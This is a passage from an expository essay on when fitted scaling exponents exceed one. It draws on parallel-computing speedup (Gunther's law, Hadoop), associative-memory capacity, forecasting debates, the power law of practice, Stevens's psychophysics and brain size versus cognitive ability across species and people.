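The coefficient σ measures contention, the time processors lose waiting for something they share. If κ is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, an older rule under which speedup can never exceed 1/σ. If σ is 0.05, a hundred processors give a speedup of 17, and no number of processors gives more than 20. The coefficient κ measures the time spent keeping data consistent between every pair of processors. Because the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of *N*, this delay eventually outweighs the benefit of another processor, and the speedup peaks and then falls. In one version of Memcached, a program that stores data for websites, speedup peaked at about six parallel threads until engineers at Sun Microsystems wrote a patch that raised the peak to about fifty.

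If both coefficients are positive, the speedup never exceeds *N*. Yet software engineers told Gunther that they often saw more than 100 per cent efficiency. *Hadoop Superlinear Scalability* (Gunther, Puglia and Tomasette, 2015) compares such results to a perpetual motion machine, which everyone knows cannot work as advertised, but whose flaw is hard to find.

They looked for one in Hadoop, software that spreads data processing over many machines. They had it sort 100 gigabytes on rented clusters of different sizes, and the speedup was superlinear. The best fit gave σ = −0.0288, which would mean that waiting for shared equipment saved time. It also gave a small positive κ, which implied a peak speedup of 73 at 48 machines.

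Each of these machines had one disk. When the team switched to machines with four disks, the speedup became linear or slightly sublinear. The team found from system logs that a machine working alone could not write its results to one disk fast enough, so some tasks failed and had to restart. In twelve single-machine runs, zero to four tasks failed per run, and runs with more restarts took longer. With more machines, each had less to write, which eased the problem. The machines with four disks had no such failures. The bottleneck had lengthened *T*₁, the single-machine time that every speedup was measured against.

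The experiment also shows how extrapolation can go wrong. Between 10 and 20 machines, the first fitted curve has an exponent of about 1.33. Extending that exponent as a power law would predict a speedup of about 250 on 95 machines. When Gunther and colleagues added measurements from larger clusters, the revised curve peaked at 95 machines with a speedup of just under 100. Their first fit had correctly predicted a peak, but had put it at half that number of machines.

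*On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing* (Burgess, 2018) considers what could keep an exponent above one. Burgess sees no way to derive a negative σ from the behaviour of individual processors. It might mean that a growing system makes better use of idle capacity, but this gain lasts only until the capacity is full. He concludes that the exponent can exceed one only if output comes from interactions between pairs and not from the *N* units separately. Among *N* people there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so if every pair produced a fixed amount, output would grow almost as *N*². If people can interact with only some of the others, the exponent may lie between one and two, and Burgess explains the exponents of cities along these lines.

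Taken literally, "only" is too strong, since caches and fixed costs also produce exponents above one. But those effects fade as the system grows, whereas interactions could in principle keep adding output over a wide range of sizes. If something besides the number of units must grow, it need not be supplied separately, because the number of pairs increases automatically as units are added. Those pairs can raise or lower output. Two researchers who meet may exchange useful ideas, but in Gunther's law pairs reduce throughput because processors have to check their data against one another.

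### Counting neurons or connections

Research on artificial memory provides an example of a superlinear exponent with a known cause. An associative memory is a network of simple artificial neurons that recalls a stored pattern from a partial or damaged copy. In John Hopfield's classic 1982 design, each pair of neurons has a connection of adjustable strength. A network of *N* neurons can store about 0.14*N* patterns if a small rate of errors is acceptable, so capacity grows linearly with the number of neurons.

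Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, let neurons interact in groups of *n* instead of in pairs. The number of patterns that such a network can recall without error is approximately

*K* ≈ *N*^(*n*−1) / (2(2*n* − 3)!! ln *N*)

where (2*n* − 3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2*n* − 3. With groups of three, doubling the network from 1,000 to 2,000 neurons multiplies its capacity by 3.6, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.86.

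The picture changes if one counts the numbers that the network has to store. Suppose it keeps one connection strength for every pair or every group of three. For 1,000 neurons, the formula then implies these figures:

| | Pairs (*n* = 2) | Groups of three (*n* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns recalled without error | 72 | 24,000 |
| Individual values in those patterns | 72,000 | 24 million |
| Connection strengths | 500,000 | 166 million |
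| Strengths per remembered value | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The second network stores over 300 times as much with the same number of neurons, but it needs over 300 times as many connection strengths. In both networks, the number of connection strengths per stored value is ln *N*, which rises slowly with size. Returns are therefore slightly sublinear for an engineer who pays for each connection strength, but would be superlinear for one whose costs depend on the number of neurons.

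A network can also avoid connections among three or more neurons by using a hidden layer, a second set of neurons linked to the first by ordinary connections. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024), a review, notes that capacity can then grow as a power of the number of input neurons, or even exponentially, but that the number of hidden neurons still limits it. According to *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026), capacity in an earlier design by Krotov and Hopfield grows at most linearly with the number of hidden neurons. The 2026 paper proposes a design in which capacity grows exponentially with that number. The patterns stored in such a network must have a good deal in common, because a limited number of connection strengths can carry only a limited amount of information. The review explains that correlated patterns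 each contain less unique information, so more of them fit into the same storage.

Even for one network, the exponent depends on what counts as stored information. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities of neural networks* (2024) examines Hebbian networks, which strengthen the connections between neurons that are active together. By its measure, the number of patterns recorded in the connections grows as network size to the power of 1.2. That number is an upper limit on how many patterns the network can recall, because retrieval loses information.

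In all these cases, theorists can explain an exponent above one by the network's design. Connections multiply faster than neurons, and anyone extrapolating can ask how long that will continue.

### Improvements that arrive along with size

A fitted exponent can also exceed one because larger systems differ from smaller ones in other ways. Suppose output is *Y* = *cAR*^β, where *A* is the quality of the algorithm and *R* the resource. If larger systems tend to have better algorithms, so that *A* grows as *R*^γ, a curve fitted to *Y* and *R* has the exponent β + γ. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.4, the fitted exponent is 1.2. Enlarging a system without improving its algorithm would give an exponent of only 0.8. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of 1.2 more precise without showing that part of it comes from better algorithms.

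Computer chess shows how large this effect can be. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, rated about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, rated 3,202 on 2.4 billion. The difference in rating corresponds to an eighteenfold difference in strength. A power law through the two points has an exponent of about −1.8, which wrongly implies that more computing power makes programs worse. The exponent is negative because better algorithms more than made up for weaker hardware. If the hardware had improved over the same period, as it usually does, the gains from better algorithms would have looked like returns to hardware.

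Comparisons between species raise the same problem. Yudkowsky suggests that humans, with about four times the cortical volume of chimpanzees, get more than four times the real-world return on intelligence. If this were a scaling law, its exponent would be above one. Yudkowsky rejects that reading because human brains probably also use better algorithms. If enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough, the evolutionary path to modern humans would have been much shorter. Accumulated culture is another possible cause of the higher return.

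Burgess warns that comparing cities of different sizes assumes they have similar technology, since a mechanised city will outproduce one that relies on horses and carts, regardless of their sizes. The comparison is also between different cities at one time, and a single city may not follow the same curve as it grows.

Researchers can separate the causes experimentally by varying them one at a time, as Neumann and Gros did when they trained the same game-playing algorithm at many sizes. Köppeler and colleagues tested two ways of distributing requests with two kinds of worker, and only one of the four combinations produced superlinear speedup. Nobody can run such an experiment on the history of cities or human evolution. Separating the causes matters less if size itself causes the improvement, for example if only large laboratories can afford the experiments that lead to better algorithms.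 A forecaster may then reasonably attribute the whole effect to size, but needs evidence that the connection will last.

### Curves and causes

Defenders of superlinear exponents can reply that sublinear ones often have no agreed explanation either. Hamann and Reina describe Amdahl's law, Gunther's law and a related one as phenomenological, meaning that these laws match observed performance but are not derived from what the units do. Biologists have proposed several explanations for the 3/4 power that relates animals' energy use to their mass, and in small animals the exponent is nearer 2/3. Zhao's derivation of the same fractions for growth is also open to question, because it makes the mass of the resource and the mass of the consumers both proportional to the system's volume, which would imply an exponent of one. Researchers still use such curves within the range of their data.

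The reply is a good argument against any rule that applies only to exponents above one, because extrapolation errors are no worse for those exponents. When a resource grows a thousandfold, an error of 0.1 in the exponent doubles or halves the forecast, whether the true exponent is 0.7 or 1.2.

The economist Robin Hanson raises a more general doubt about demanding causes. In a 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that it is "way too easy" to generate new mechanisms and abstractions. He said people should first test them on familiar matters, where evidence is plentiful, and rely on proven ones when they reason about the distant future. Hanson favours the "outside view", predicting from similar past cases instead of from the details of the present one. Some psychological evidence supports this approach, since imagining the details of their Christmas shopping makes people more optimistic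 and less accurate about when they will finish it. Hanson applied the method to economic history, counted four earlier jumps in the rate of growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry), and predicted that after the next one output would take between a week and a month to double.

Yudkowsky's answer draws on the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, a relation called the Phillips curve. When the American central bank tried to exploit it by accepting more inflation, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded in 1976 that a relation observed under one policy may not hold under another, and that economists should model the behaviour that produces it.

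Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had extended the trend past the point at which a cheap computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the trend should stay the same, since engineers produce it. If the engineers were minds running a million times as fast as people, it would be odd for the next generation of chips still to take eighteen months. Yudkowsky also thought Hanson's estimates were biased downwards because his models of the future left out faster, larger and better-designed minds. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean treating it as negligible, and that every model has to leave out important factors.

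Yudkowsky's second objection is that different people reach different answers using the outside view. Kurzweil compares advanced AI to the history of computer chips and Hanson compares it to farming and industry, while one online commenter placed it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never yet come true. But causal models have the same weakness, and Yudkowsky concedes that complicated ones are hard to fit to limited data. Lucas's argument is stronger on the narrower question of when a curve will stop holding. Gunther's fitted curve correctly predicted a peak in Hadoop's speedup, but it gave no indication that different disks would remove the superlinear effect.

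Yudkowsky uses the argument against forecasts he considers too slow, but it applies equally to fast ones. If a superlinear exponent depends on interactions, idle capacity or accompanying improvements in algorithms, it will change when they do. Requiring a tested cause is therefore too strict for predictions within or slightly beyond the measured range, but reasonable for predictions far outside it, whether the exponent is above or below one. The computing cases justify extra caution about exponents above one. Queues and coordination overhead usually persist or worsen as a system grows, while the gains from caches and from relieving a bottleneck run out. Köppeler and colleagues say of their own system that superlinear growth is "always transient". An unexplained exponent of 1.2 is therefore more likely to fall over a thousandfold increase in size than an unexplained exponent of 0.7 is to rise.

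## Power laws in practice, memory and perception

Psychologists have been fitting scaling laws to individual people for about a century. In most of this work, the resource is practice, the output is speed or accuracy, and returns diminish. Exponents above one occur in research on perception, but they describe how strongly people feel a stimulus.

### The power law of practice

In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, two computer scientists who studied human learning, argued that the time people take over a task falls as a power of the number of times they have done it:

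*T* = *B* × *N*^−α

Here *T* is the time on trial *N*, *B* is the time on the first trial and α is a small positive number. Suppose the first attempt takes 10 seconds and α is 0.3. The tenth attempt then takes 5 seconds, the hundredth 2.5 and the thousandth about 1.3. Doubling practice cuts the time by 19 per cent, and halving the time takes ten times as much practice. Speed, the reciprocal of time, therefore grows in proportion to the trial number raised to the power 0.3.

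Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, tried to explain the law with a computer model of a task devised by the psychologist Robert Seibel. People saw a row of ten lights, some of them lit, and pressed the matching buttons. There were 1,023 possible combinations, and response times followed a power law over more than 75,000 trials. In the model, a learner stores patterns, or "chunks", at a constant average rate and can then handle several lights in one step. Large chunks save more time than small ones but are useful less often, so progress slows as the patterns still to be learned get rarer. A particular arrangement of two lights turns up about once in four trials, one of five about once in 32, and one of all ten about once in a thousand.

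Rosenbloom and Newell's simulation of 72,633 trials produced a curve close to a power law. If the program had stored a chunk at every opportunity, it would have mastered all the combinations in three or four passes, so they slowed it down by giving each opportunity a 1 per cent chance of success. Their model explains why a learner might slow down, but they chose how fast the program learned.

The same law gives superlinear returns if one counts finished work against hours spent. In the example above, the total time for the first *N* trials grows roughly as *N*^0.7, so the number of trials completed grows as hours worked to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Someone who works twice as long finishes 2.7 times as much, because practice in the early hours makes the later ones more productive. The effect fades as the worker approaches the shortest possible time for the task, and output then grows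 in proportion to hours.

### How averaging produces a power law

Newell and Rosenbloom based their case on 15 experiments, ranging from motor skills to problem solving. They averaged the participants' times in each experiment and compared two curves:

power law: *T* = *A* + *BN*^−α

exponential law: *T* = *A* + *Be*^−*rN*

In both formulas, *A* is the time that remains after unlimited practice. On an exponential curve, every trial removes the same share of the excess over *A*. On a power curve, that share shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, as if people were losing their ability to learn. The power law fitted better in all 15 experiments, and many later theories of skill assumed it.

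Averaging can create this pattern by itself. Suppose half the students in a class eliminate 63 per cent of their remaining errors in every hour of study, and the other half eliminate 10 per cent. The average number of errors per student falls by about 36 per cent in the first hour. After ten hours, the slow students make nearly all the remaining errors, so the average falls by only 10 per cent an hour. The class seems to be learning more slowly, even though each student is still improving at the same rate.

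*Power laws of learning and forgetting* turns this observation into a proof. Suppose a student with learning rate μ still gets a test item wrong with probability *e*^−μ*t* after study time *t*. Suppose also that learning rates across students follow a gamma distribution, a flexible bell-like or falling curve with shape *a* and scale *b*. Its density is

*f*(μ) = μ^(*a*−1) *e*^(−μ/*b*) / (Γ(*a*) *b*^*a*)

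where Γ(*a*) is a constant that makes the total probability one. To find the average error rate, multiply each student's error rate by the density and integrate:

∫ *e*^(−μ*t*) *f*(μ) dμ = [1/(Γ(*a*) *b*^*a*)] ∫ μ^(*a*−1) *e*^(−μ(*t* + 1/*b*)) dμ

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. The one on the right equals Γ(*a*)/(*t* + 1/*b*)^*a*, so the average error rate is

(1 + *bt*)^−*a*

For large *t*, this is a power law with exponent −*a*. The mean of the gamma distribution is *ab* and its variance is *ab*², so *a* is the square of the mean divided by the variance. The exponent of the average curve therefore depends only on how much the students differ from one another and contains no information about how any of them learns.

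With *a* and *b* both equal to one, the class compares with a student of average learning rate as follows:

| Study time | Student's errors | Class's errors | Student's items per error | Class's items per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% | 2.7 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 20% | 55 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.012% | 10% | 8,100 | 10 |

The number of items per error, the reciprocal of the error rate, grows exponentially for the student, faster than any power law, and linearly for the class. Real students make occasional slips however long they study, so the exponential growth in the table cannot continue for long.

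The gamma distribution is the only one that gives exactly this formula, but others approximate it. If learning rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, or follow the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, the average error rate soon falls in proportion to 1/*t*. In both cases some students hardly learn at all, and after long study they account for most of the average error. If every student learns at some minimum rate or faster, the average eventually falls exponentially. In simulated experiments with 20 learning episodes and widely varying rates, a power law fitted the average better than an exponential once there were more than a few students, even though every student followed an exponential exactly.

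The derivation also applies to one student learning words of varying difficulty, and to a language model repeatedly attempting a set of problems. A power law in one person's results may therefore be real and still come from many exponential processes running at different rates.

### Testing individual learners

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort avoided averaging in a 2000 study of 17 data sets on visual search, memory search, counting, arithmetic and motor learning. They fitted power and exponential curves separately to each participant's data in each condition, and sometimes to the data for a single test item. The exponential fitted better in most cases, and they proposed replacing the power law of practice with an exponential law.

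Two doubts remained. The exponential might have fit better because its formula is flexible enough to match more kinds of data. Some learners also improve slowly at first, which counts against a power curve because it falls most steeply at the start. The same three researchers and a new colleague addressed both doubts in *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018). They compared the curves by an estimate of how well each would predict new data, and added versions of both laws that allow a slow start. One of the exponential versions did best in 15 of the 17 data sets. The power law with a slow start did best in the other two, both from mental arithmetic, though its lead in one was negligible.

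The choice of curve matters most for extrapolation. For one participant who practised a sequence of key presses, the exponential put the first trial at 6.3 seconds and the typical time after unlimited practice at 1.71 seconds. The power law put them at 15.9 and 0.11 seconds, both of which Evans and colleagues consider implausible.

The version of the exponential with a slow start is

*T* = *A* + *B*(τ + 1)/(τ + *e*^*rN*)

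where τ sets the length of the delay. If τ is above one, each trial at first saves more time than the one before, until *e*^*rN* reaches τ. With τ = 20 and *r* = 0.05, returns to practice increase for about 60 trials and diminish afterwards. The best-performing curve included a delay in 13 of the 17 data sets. One likely cause is a change of method. In "alphabet arithmetic", people check statements such as F + 9 = O by counting through the alphabet, and later they simply remember the answer. Once they have memorised the answers, this source of increasing returns is gone.

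The change can also be abrupt. Evans and colleagues found sudden transitions in 71 per cent of the practice records from another alphabet-arithmetic experiment, by the psychologist Timothy Rickard. Some people occasionally went back to the slow method, and even the delayed exponential described their records poorly. Donner and Hardy found a similar result in four other tasks, as the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes. The average curves were smooth and followed the power law well, but a smooth curve best described only 14 to 22 per cent of individual participants. The others improved in steps. Donner and Hardy fitted a separate power law to each stretch between steps, so the two groups of researchers still disagree about the shape of the smooth parts.

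Research on forgetting has produced much the same argument. Anderson (1999) gives memory retrieval time as a constant plus a power of the time since learning, and notes the objection that averages of exponentials can look like power functions. According to *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, an analysis of over 200 forgetting studies found that (1 + *t*)^−1 fit the results best. Under this function, memory falls to half its initial level after one unit of time and to a tenth after nine. Most of these studies averaged across people. Exponential forgetting by each person could produce this average curve only if many people forgot almost nothing during the experiment, which is plausible when the experiment is short.

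### Stevens's law and electric shock

From the 1950s the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to assign numbers to the strength of their sensations. He found that felt intensity was approximately proportional to *I*^β, where *I* is the physical intensity of the stimulus. An older law, proposed by Gustav Fechner, made sensation grow as the logarithm of the stimulus, on the assumption that all just noticeable differences feel equally large. Under Stevens's law the exponent varies from one sense to another:

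| Sensation | What doubles | Exponent β | Change in felt intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a target in the dark | light | 0.33 | ×1.26 |
| Loudness of a tone | sound pressure | 0.67 | ×1.59 |
| Length of a line | length | 1.0 | ×2 |
| Effort of squeezing | muscle force | 1.7 | ×3.25 |
| Electric shock to the fingers | current | 3.5 | ×11.3 |

The shock exponent, which comes from human judgements, is clearly superlinear. It is not evidence about returns to intelligence, because an electric current is not a resource that a mind uses to think, and a stronger sensation is not a better performance. A large exponent can also mean little outside the range of the measurements. Stevens and his colleagues used currents from 0.38 to 1.15 milliamperes, a threefold range. A thousandfold increase would produce a current that can kill, but the law predicts a sensation about 30 billion times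 as strong.

Kornbrot points out in *Human Psychophysical Functions, an Update* that researchers usually test Stevens's law on doubly logarithmic axes. A power law is a straight line on these axes, but over a threefold range many other curves would look nearly straight too. The range can also affect the exponent, because people tend to use a similar range of numbers however widely the stimuli vary. Someone who always uses numbers from 1 to 50 will produce an exponent of 3.6 if the stimuli span a factor of 3, and 0.34 if they span a factor of 100,000. These values are close to Stevens's figures for shock and brightness, though range explains only part of the variation in exponents between senses.

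The exponent also varies with the details of the stimulus, the method of response and the physical unit. RIT's *Stevens' Power Law* lists an exponent of 0.33 for the brightness of a target five degrees wide and 0.5 for a point of light. For vibration on a finger, the exponent is 0.95 at 60 cycles a second and 0.6 at 250. Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents Stevens' Power Law* gives 1.3 for the sweetness of sugar and 0.8 for saccharine, so doubling the concentration more than doubles the perceived sweetness of sugar but less than doubles that of saccharine. Listeners who judge the differences between sounds usually produce lower exponents for loudness than listeners who judge ratios. Sound energy grows as the square of sound pressure, so an exponent of 0.67 for pressure is 0.33 for energy.

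Stevens could avoid numerical ratings by having people match one sensation to another, for example by squeezing a handle as hard as a light seemed bright. Given the exponents in the table, the force should grow as the light's intensity to the power 0.33/1.7, or about 0.19. This ratio cannot show whether either sensation grows superlinearly, just as the rate of exchange between computers and researchers cannot show whether the returns to them are superlinear.

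### One principle or many

Power laws turn up so often in psychology that some researchers suspect a common cause. Kello and colleagues make this case in *Scaling laws in cognitive sciences* (2010), which covers perception, memory and language. They connect the laws to multiplicative interactions among the parts of the mind, and to systems near a critical point. The standard example is a pile of sand so steep that one more grain may move a few others or set off an avalanche of any size. A system that reaches such a state without anyone adjusting it is called "self-organised".

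The argument had begun some years earlier, over small variations in people's performance when they repeat a task many times. In some experiments these variations resemble 1/*f* noise, in which the power at each frequency *f* is proportional to 1/*f*, so slow drifts are larger than quick fluctuations. In 2003, Guy Van Orden and two colleagues took such noise as evidence that "purposive behavior originates in self-organized criticality" and proposed rebuilding cognitive psychology on that basis.

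Wagenmakers, Farrell and Ratcliff, in *Human Cognition and a Pile of Sand*, replied that the analyses did not test the hypothesis, and that confirming it would not have been firm evidence for the new framework. They thought most of the data showed only short-lived correlations between successive trials. They also considered self-organised criticality too vague, and preferred specific models of specific tasks. Their main alternative came from the economist Clive Granger, who had shown in 1980 that many independent processes can add up to something like 1/*f* noise if the influence of each one's past decays exponentially, at a rate that differs between processes. Similar mathematics explains how a group of learners with exponential individual learning curves can have a combined curve that follows a power law.

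Van Orden, Holden and Turvey (2005) replied by defending their reading of the data and arguing that 1/*f* noise should be expected if living things organise their own behaviour. Even if that is right, finding such noise does not show that they do, because Granger's independent processes would also produce it. After other researchers introduced a new method for telling lasting correlations from brief ones, Farrell, Wagenmakers and Ratcliff (2006) questioned in *1/f noise in human cognition* whether the noise is as widespread as its proponents supposed.

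These noise exponents do not measure returns to a resource, so a mind near a critical point could still improve with practice at an exponent of 0.3. A general principle would help with extrapolation if it predicted particular exponents and where each law stops holding. Criticality has not done this for practice or sensation. Rosenbloom and Newell's model at least implies an end point for Seibel's task, since a learner with a chunk for each of the 1,023 combinations has no more chunks to gain.

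## Brain size, neuron number and cognitive ability

The exponents for practice describe brains of roughly fixed size. Researchers study the effect of extra brain tissue by comparing species, or people whose brains differ slightly in volume. In both cases, larger brains tend to go with higher ability. Estimating an exponent from that tendency is much harder, partly because brains of the same mass can hold very different numbers of neurons.

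### From brain mass to neuron number

Large animals have large brains, whether or not they are clever. Among mammals, brain mass grows as about the 3/4 power of body mass, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. A muskrat weighs 16 times as much as a mouse and has a brain about eight times as heavy. A cow's brain is over 100 times as large as a mouse's, but cows don't seem any cleverer. Biologists therefore devised the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for an animal of its size. Humans score 7.5, bottlenose dolphins 5.3 and oxen 0.5.

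Neuron counts are a more direct measure of what a brain has to think with. To obtain them, researchers dissolve brain tissue into a soup of loose cell nuclei and count the nuclei that belong to neurons. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compared such counts for 41 species of mammal. The mass of the cerebral cortex grew as the number of its neurons to the power 1.087 in primates and 1.688 in other mammals. Here an exponent above one is a disadvantage, because it describes how much tissue the neurons take up:

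| | Primates | Other mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Cortical mass needed for twice the neurons | ×2.1 | ×3.2 |
| Cortical mass needed for ten times the neurons | ×12 | ×49 |
| Neurons gained by doubling cortical mass | ×1.9 | ×1.5 |

The difference comes from the size of the neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues compare brain tissue to a bowl of peaches, where fewer stones per litre means larger peaches. In most mammals, a cortex with more neurons also has larger ones, counting all their branches, but in primates the average neuron hardly grows. A human cortex has 16 billion neurons and weighs about 1.2 kilograms. Scientific American estimates that a rodent with as many neurons in its whole brain as a human would need a brain of about 45 kilograms, if its brain scaled like other rodents'.

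Birds pack their neurons more tightly still. *Bird brains* reports, from counts by Olkowicz and colleagues, that the brains of songbirds and parrots contain about twice as many neurons as primate brains of similar size. In *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022) assembled counts for 251 species of reptile, bird and mammal. They found that the scaling of neuron number had undergone only four major shifts in over 300 million years, which came with the first birds, the first mammals, the primates, and a group of land birds that includes owls, parrots and songbirds. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has 83 million neurons in its brain, while a 4.5-gram bird called the goldcrest has 164 million.

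Parrots therefore differ from reptiles, and monkeys from large rodents, in neuron number even where they may not differ in brain mass. But the location of the neurons also matters. For their body mass, birds have about 17 times as many neurons as reptiles in the telencephalon, the forebrain region associated with higher cognition, and 45 times as many in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. For mammals, the figures are 9 and 69. Researchers who relate cognitive ability to neuron number therefore have to decide whether to include the cerebellum.

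### Ranking species by ability

Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others*, gathered published experiments on 24 genera of nonhuman primates, covering nine kinds of problem and 30 procedures. Because scores from different procedures cannot be pooled, they kept only the ranks from each procedure and fitted a statistical model to them. In one procedure, seven chimpanzees or bonobos and 16 macaques had to work food off bent wires of 40 shapes, and the apes ranked first because they did better on every type of wire. Across all the procedures, some genera did consistently better on unrelated problems, and the great apes outperformed all other groups.

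Deaner and three co-authors tested eight measures of brain size against these results in a 2007 sequel, *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability*. Whole-brain size and neocortex size both predicted ability well, but the measures that corrected for body size did not. Deaner still thought some correction was necessary. He pointed out in Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* that elephants and whales have larger brains than people, and that men have larger brains than women without a consistent difference in IQ.

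A genus that wins narrowly gets the same rank as one that wins by a wide margin, so the analysis shows which genera do better but not how much a doubling of brain size is worth. Numerical scores do not solve the problem. Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023), in *The ten-million-year explosion*, describe a 1999 study by Beran, Gibson and Rumbaugh of 116 primates from 12 genera. The animals learned which of several cues brought a reward, and then the rewards changed. Their scores on a "transfer index" of flexibility followed a straight line:

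index = 0.05 × cranial capacity in cm³ − 7.2

Every extra cubic centimetre adds the same amount to the index, so marginal returns are constant. But the exponent at a capacity of *C* is *C*/(*C* − 144), which is 1.56 at 400 cm³. Below 144 cm³ the index is negative and has no exponent. The returns look superlinear because the index reaches zero at 144 cm³, although that point does not mark an absence of intelligence.

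In the largest experiment of this kind, MacLean and colleagues (2014) used two tasks to test self-control in 567 animals from 36 species, including 23 primate species and seven bird species. In one, the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The experimenter then substitutes a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to an opening instead of reaching straight for the visible food. Absolute brain size best predicted success across species, and brain size relative to body mass had no significant effect except among primates.

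Few of those species were birds, and none were crows or ravens. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to 25 birds of these three species, with ten trials each. Their results compare with MacLean's as follows:

| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Correct first attempts |
|---|---|---|
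| Gorilla | 490.4 | 94.4% |
| Orangutan | 377.4 | 99.1% |
| Chimpanzee | 368.4 | 100% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89.0 | 80.0% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92.0% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97.0% |

An orangutan's brain is 4.2 times as large as a macaque's, and its success rate is 1.24 times as high, which gives an exponent of 0.15. Its odds of success are 110 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for the macaque, which gives an exponent of 2.3. The experiment gives no reason to prefer success rates over odds, or odds over success rates. Comparing the raven with the chimpanzee gives an exponent of zero, but both species got every trial right, and a harder task might have shown a difference between them.

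Even the ranking of species depends on the test. Kabadayi and colleagues found that, among ten bird species, those with larger brains did better. But four of the species in MacLean's sample improved during the ten trials, so some of their failures may have come from unfamiliarity with transparent objects. In *Self-control has a social role in primates*, Dunbar and Shultz (2025) reanalysed results from five tasks that others had used to measure inhibition in primates. The results fell into two groups, so the tasks do not all measure the same ability.

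Brains also do much more than solve problems. *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size* (2026) found that brain size in primates predicts sensory and motor functions about as strongly as it predicts cognition. Neuron counts also reflect more than cognition. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) calculate that body mass alone accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in forebrain neuron numbers among mammals, and about 90 per cent among primates. They consider neuron counts one of many influences on cognition, and too noisy to predict what a particular species can do.

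### Brain volume and IQ in people

Comparing people with one another avoids the differences between species in body plan and way of life. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies of brain volume and IQ, with more than 8,000 participants. The average correlation was 0.24, so volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in IQ. They also found signs that researchers had often left weak results unpublished, which would make the published correlations too high.

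Nave and colleagues (2019) registered their analysis in advance to avoid selective reporting. Using brain scans of 13,608 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a short reasoning test. They adjusted for age, sex, height, socioeconomic background and genetic ancestry, which could otherwise produce a link between brain size and test scores. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher, because a short test measures reasoning imprecisely. The correlation between brain volume and years of education was 0.12.

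With a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, people whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average score, on average, 3.6 IQ points above the mean. A standard deviation is roughly 10 per cent of brain volume, and doubling the volume takes about seven successive 10 per cent increases, so a linear extrapolation gives about 26 points per doubling. This goes well beyond the range of healthy human brains. It also cannot give a scaling exponent, because IQ has no true zero.

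Brain volume is only an indirect measure of neuron number. The essay *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count* notes that nobody seems to have compared people's IQs with their neuron counts, because the counting method destroys the brain. Caspar and colleagues report that indirect measures of neuron number show a moderate link with intelligence, which differs between men and women. They also report that guppies bred for larger brains do better on cognitive tests, but laboratory mice with more neurons do not.

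### Why people with similar brains differ so much

These correlations make it more puzzling that people differ so much in ability when their brains differ by less than a factor of two. If brains followed the law that Kaplan and colleagues found for language models, 10 per cent more adjustable connections would reduce a brain's prediction loss by only 0.7 per cent.

One proposed answer is that the differences in loss are tiny, but each small improvement makes many more tasks possible. Another is that the differences in ability are also tiny, and only look large because tests concentrate on tasks that some people can do and others cannot. IQ tests leave out tasks that almost everyone can do, such as recognising a face or following a conversation, and tasks that nobody can do, such as multiplying hundred-digit numbers at a glance.

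Both answers may be partly right, but they only explain how a small difference in brain size could look like a large difference in ability. If size were the main cause, brain volume and IQ would correlate strongly, unless people's brains differ greatly in neuron density. The correlation is 0.24, which leaves 94 per cent of the variation in IQ unexplained by volume.

A third answer therefore involves causes other than size. Everyone carries some slightly harmful mutations, which might make signals between neurons noisier. Noise would impair reasoning that takes many steps the most. It might also explain why people with higher IQs tend to react faster, since a brain with clearer signals needs less time to decide. Genes could also affect how quickly connections between neurons change during learning. This speed is similar to a model's learning rate, which engineers can adjust to alter its performance.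 Interests also matter, because a child who enjoys mathematics will practise it unprompted and so learn from different data.

Such causes would largely cancel out when researchers average over a species, which could explain why brain size predicts ability better between species than between people. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues report that some researchers attribute differences between individuals to mutations and differences between species to anatomy, while others, including themselves, think the same general ability varies in both cases. They cite a correlation of 0.92 between the two patterns of variation, but it holds only for tests on which scores vary widely. The third answer fits the human data best. If it is right, we can learn little about returns to brain size from people's large differences in ability, because most of those differences have other causes.

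### Energy, delay and wiring

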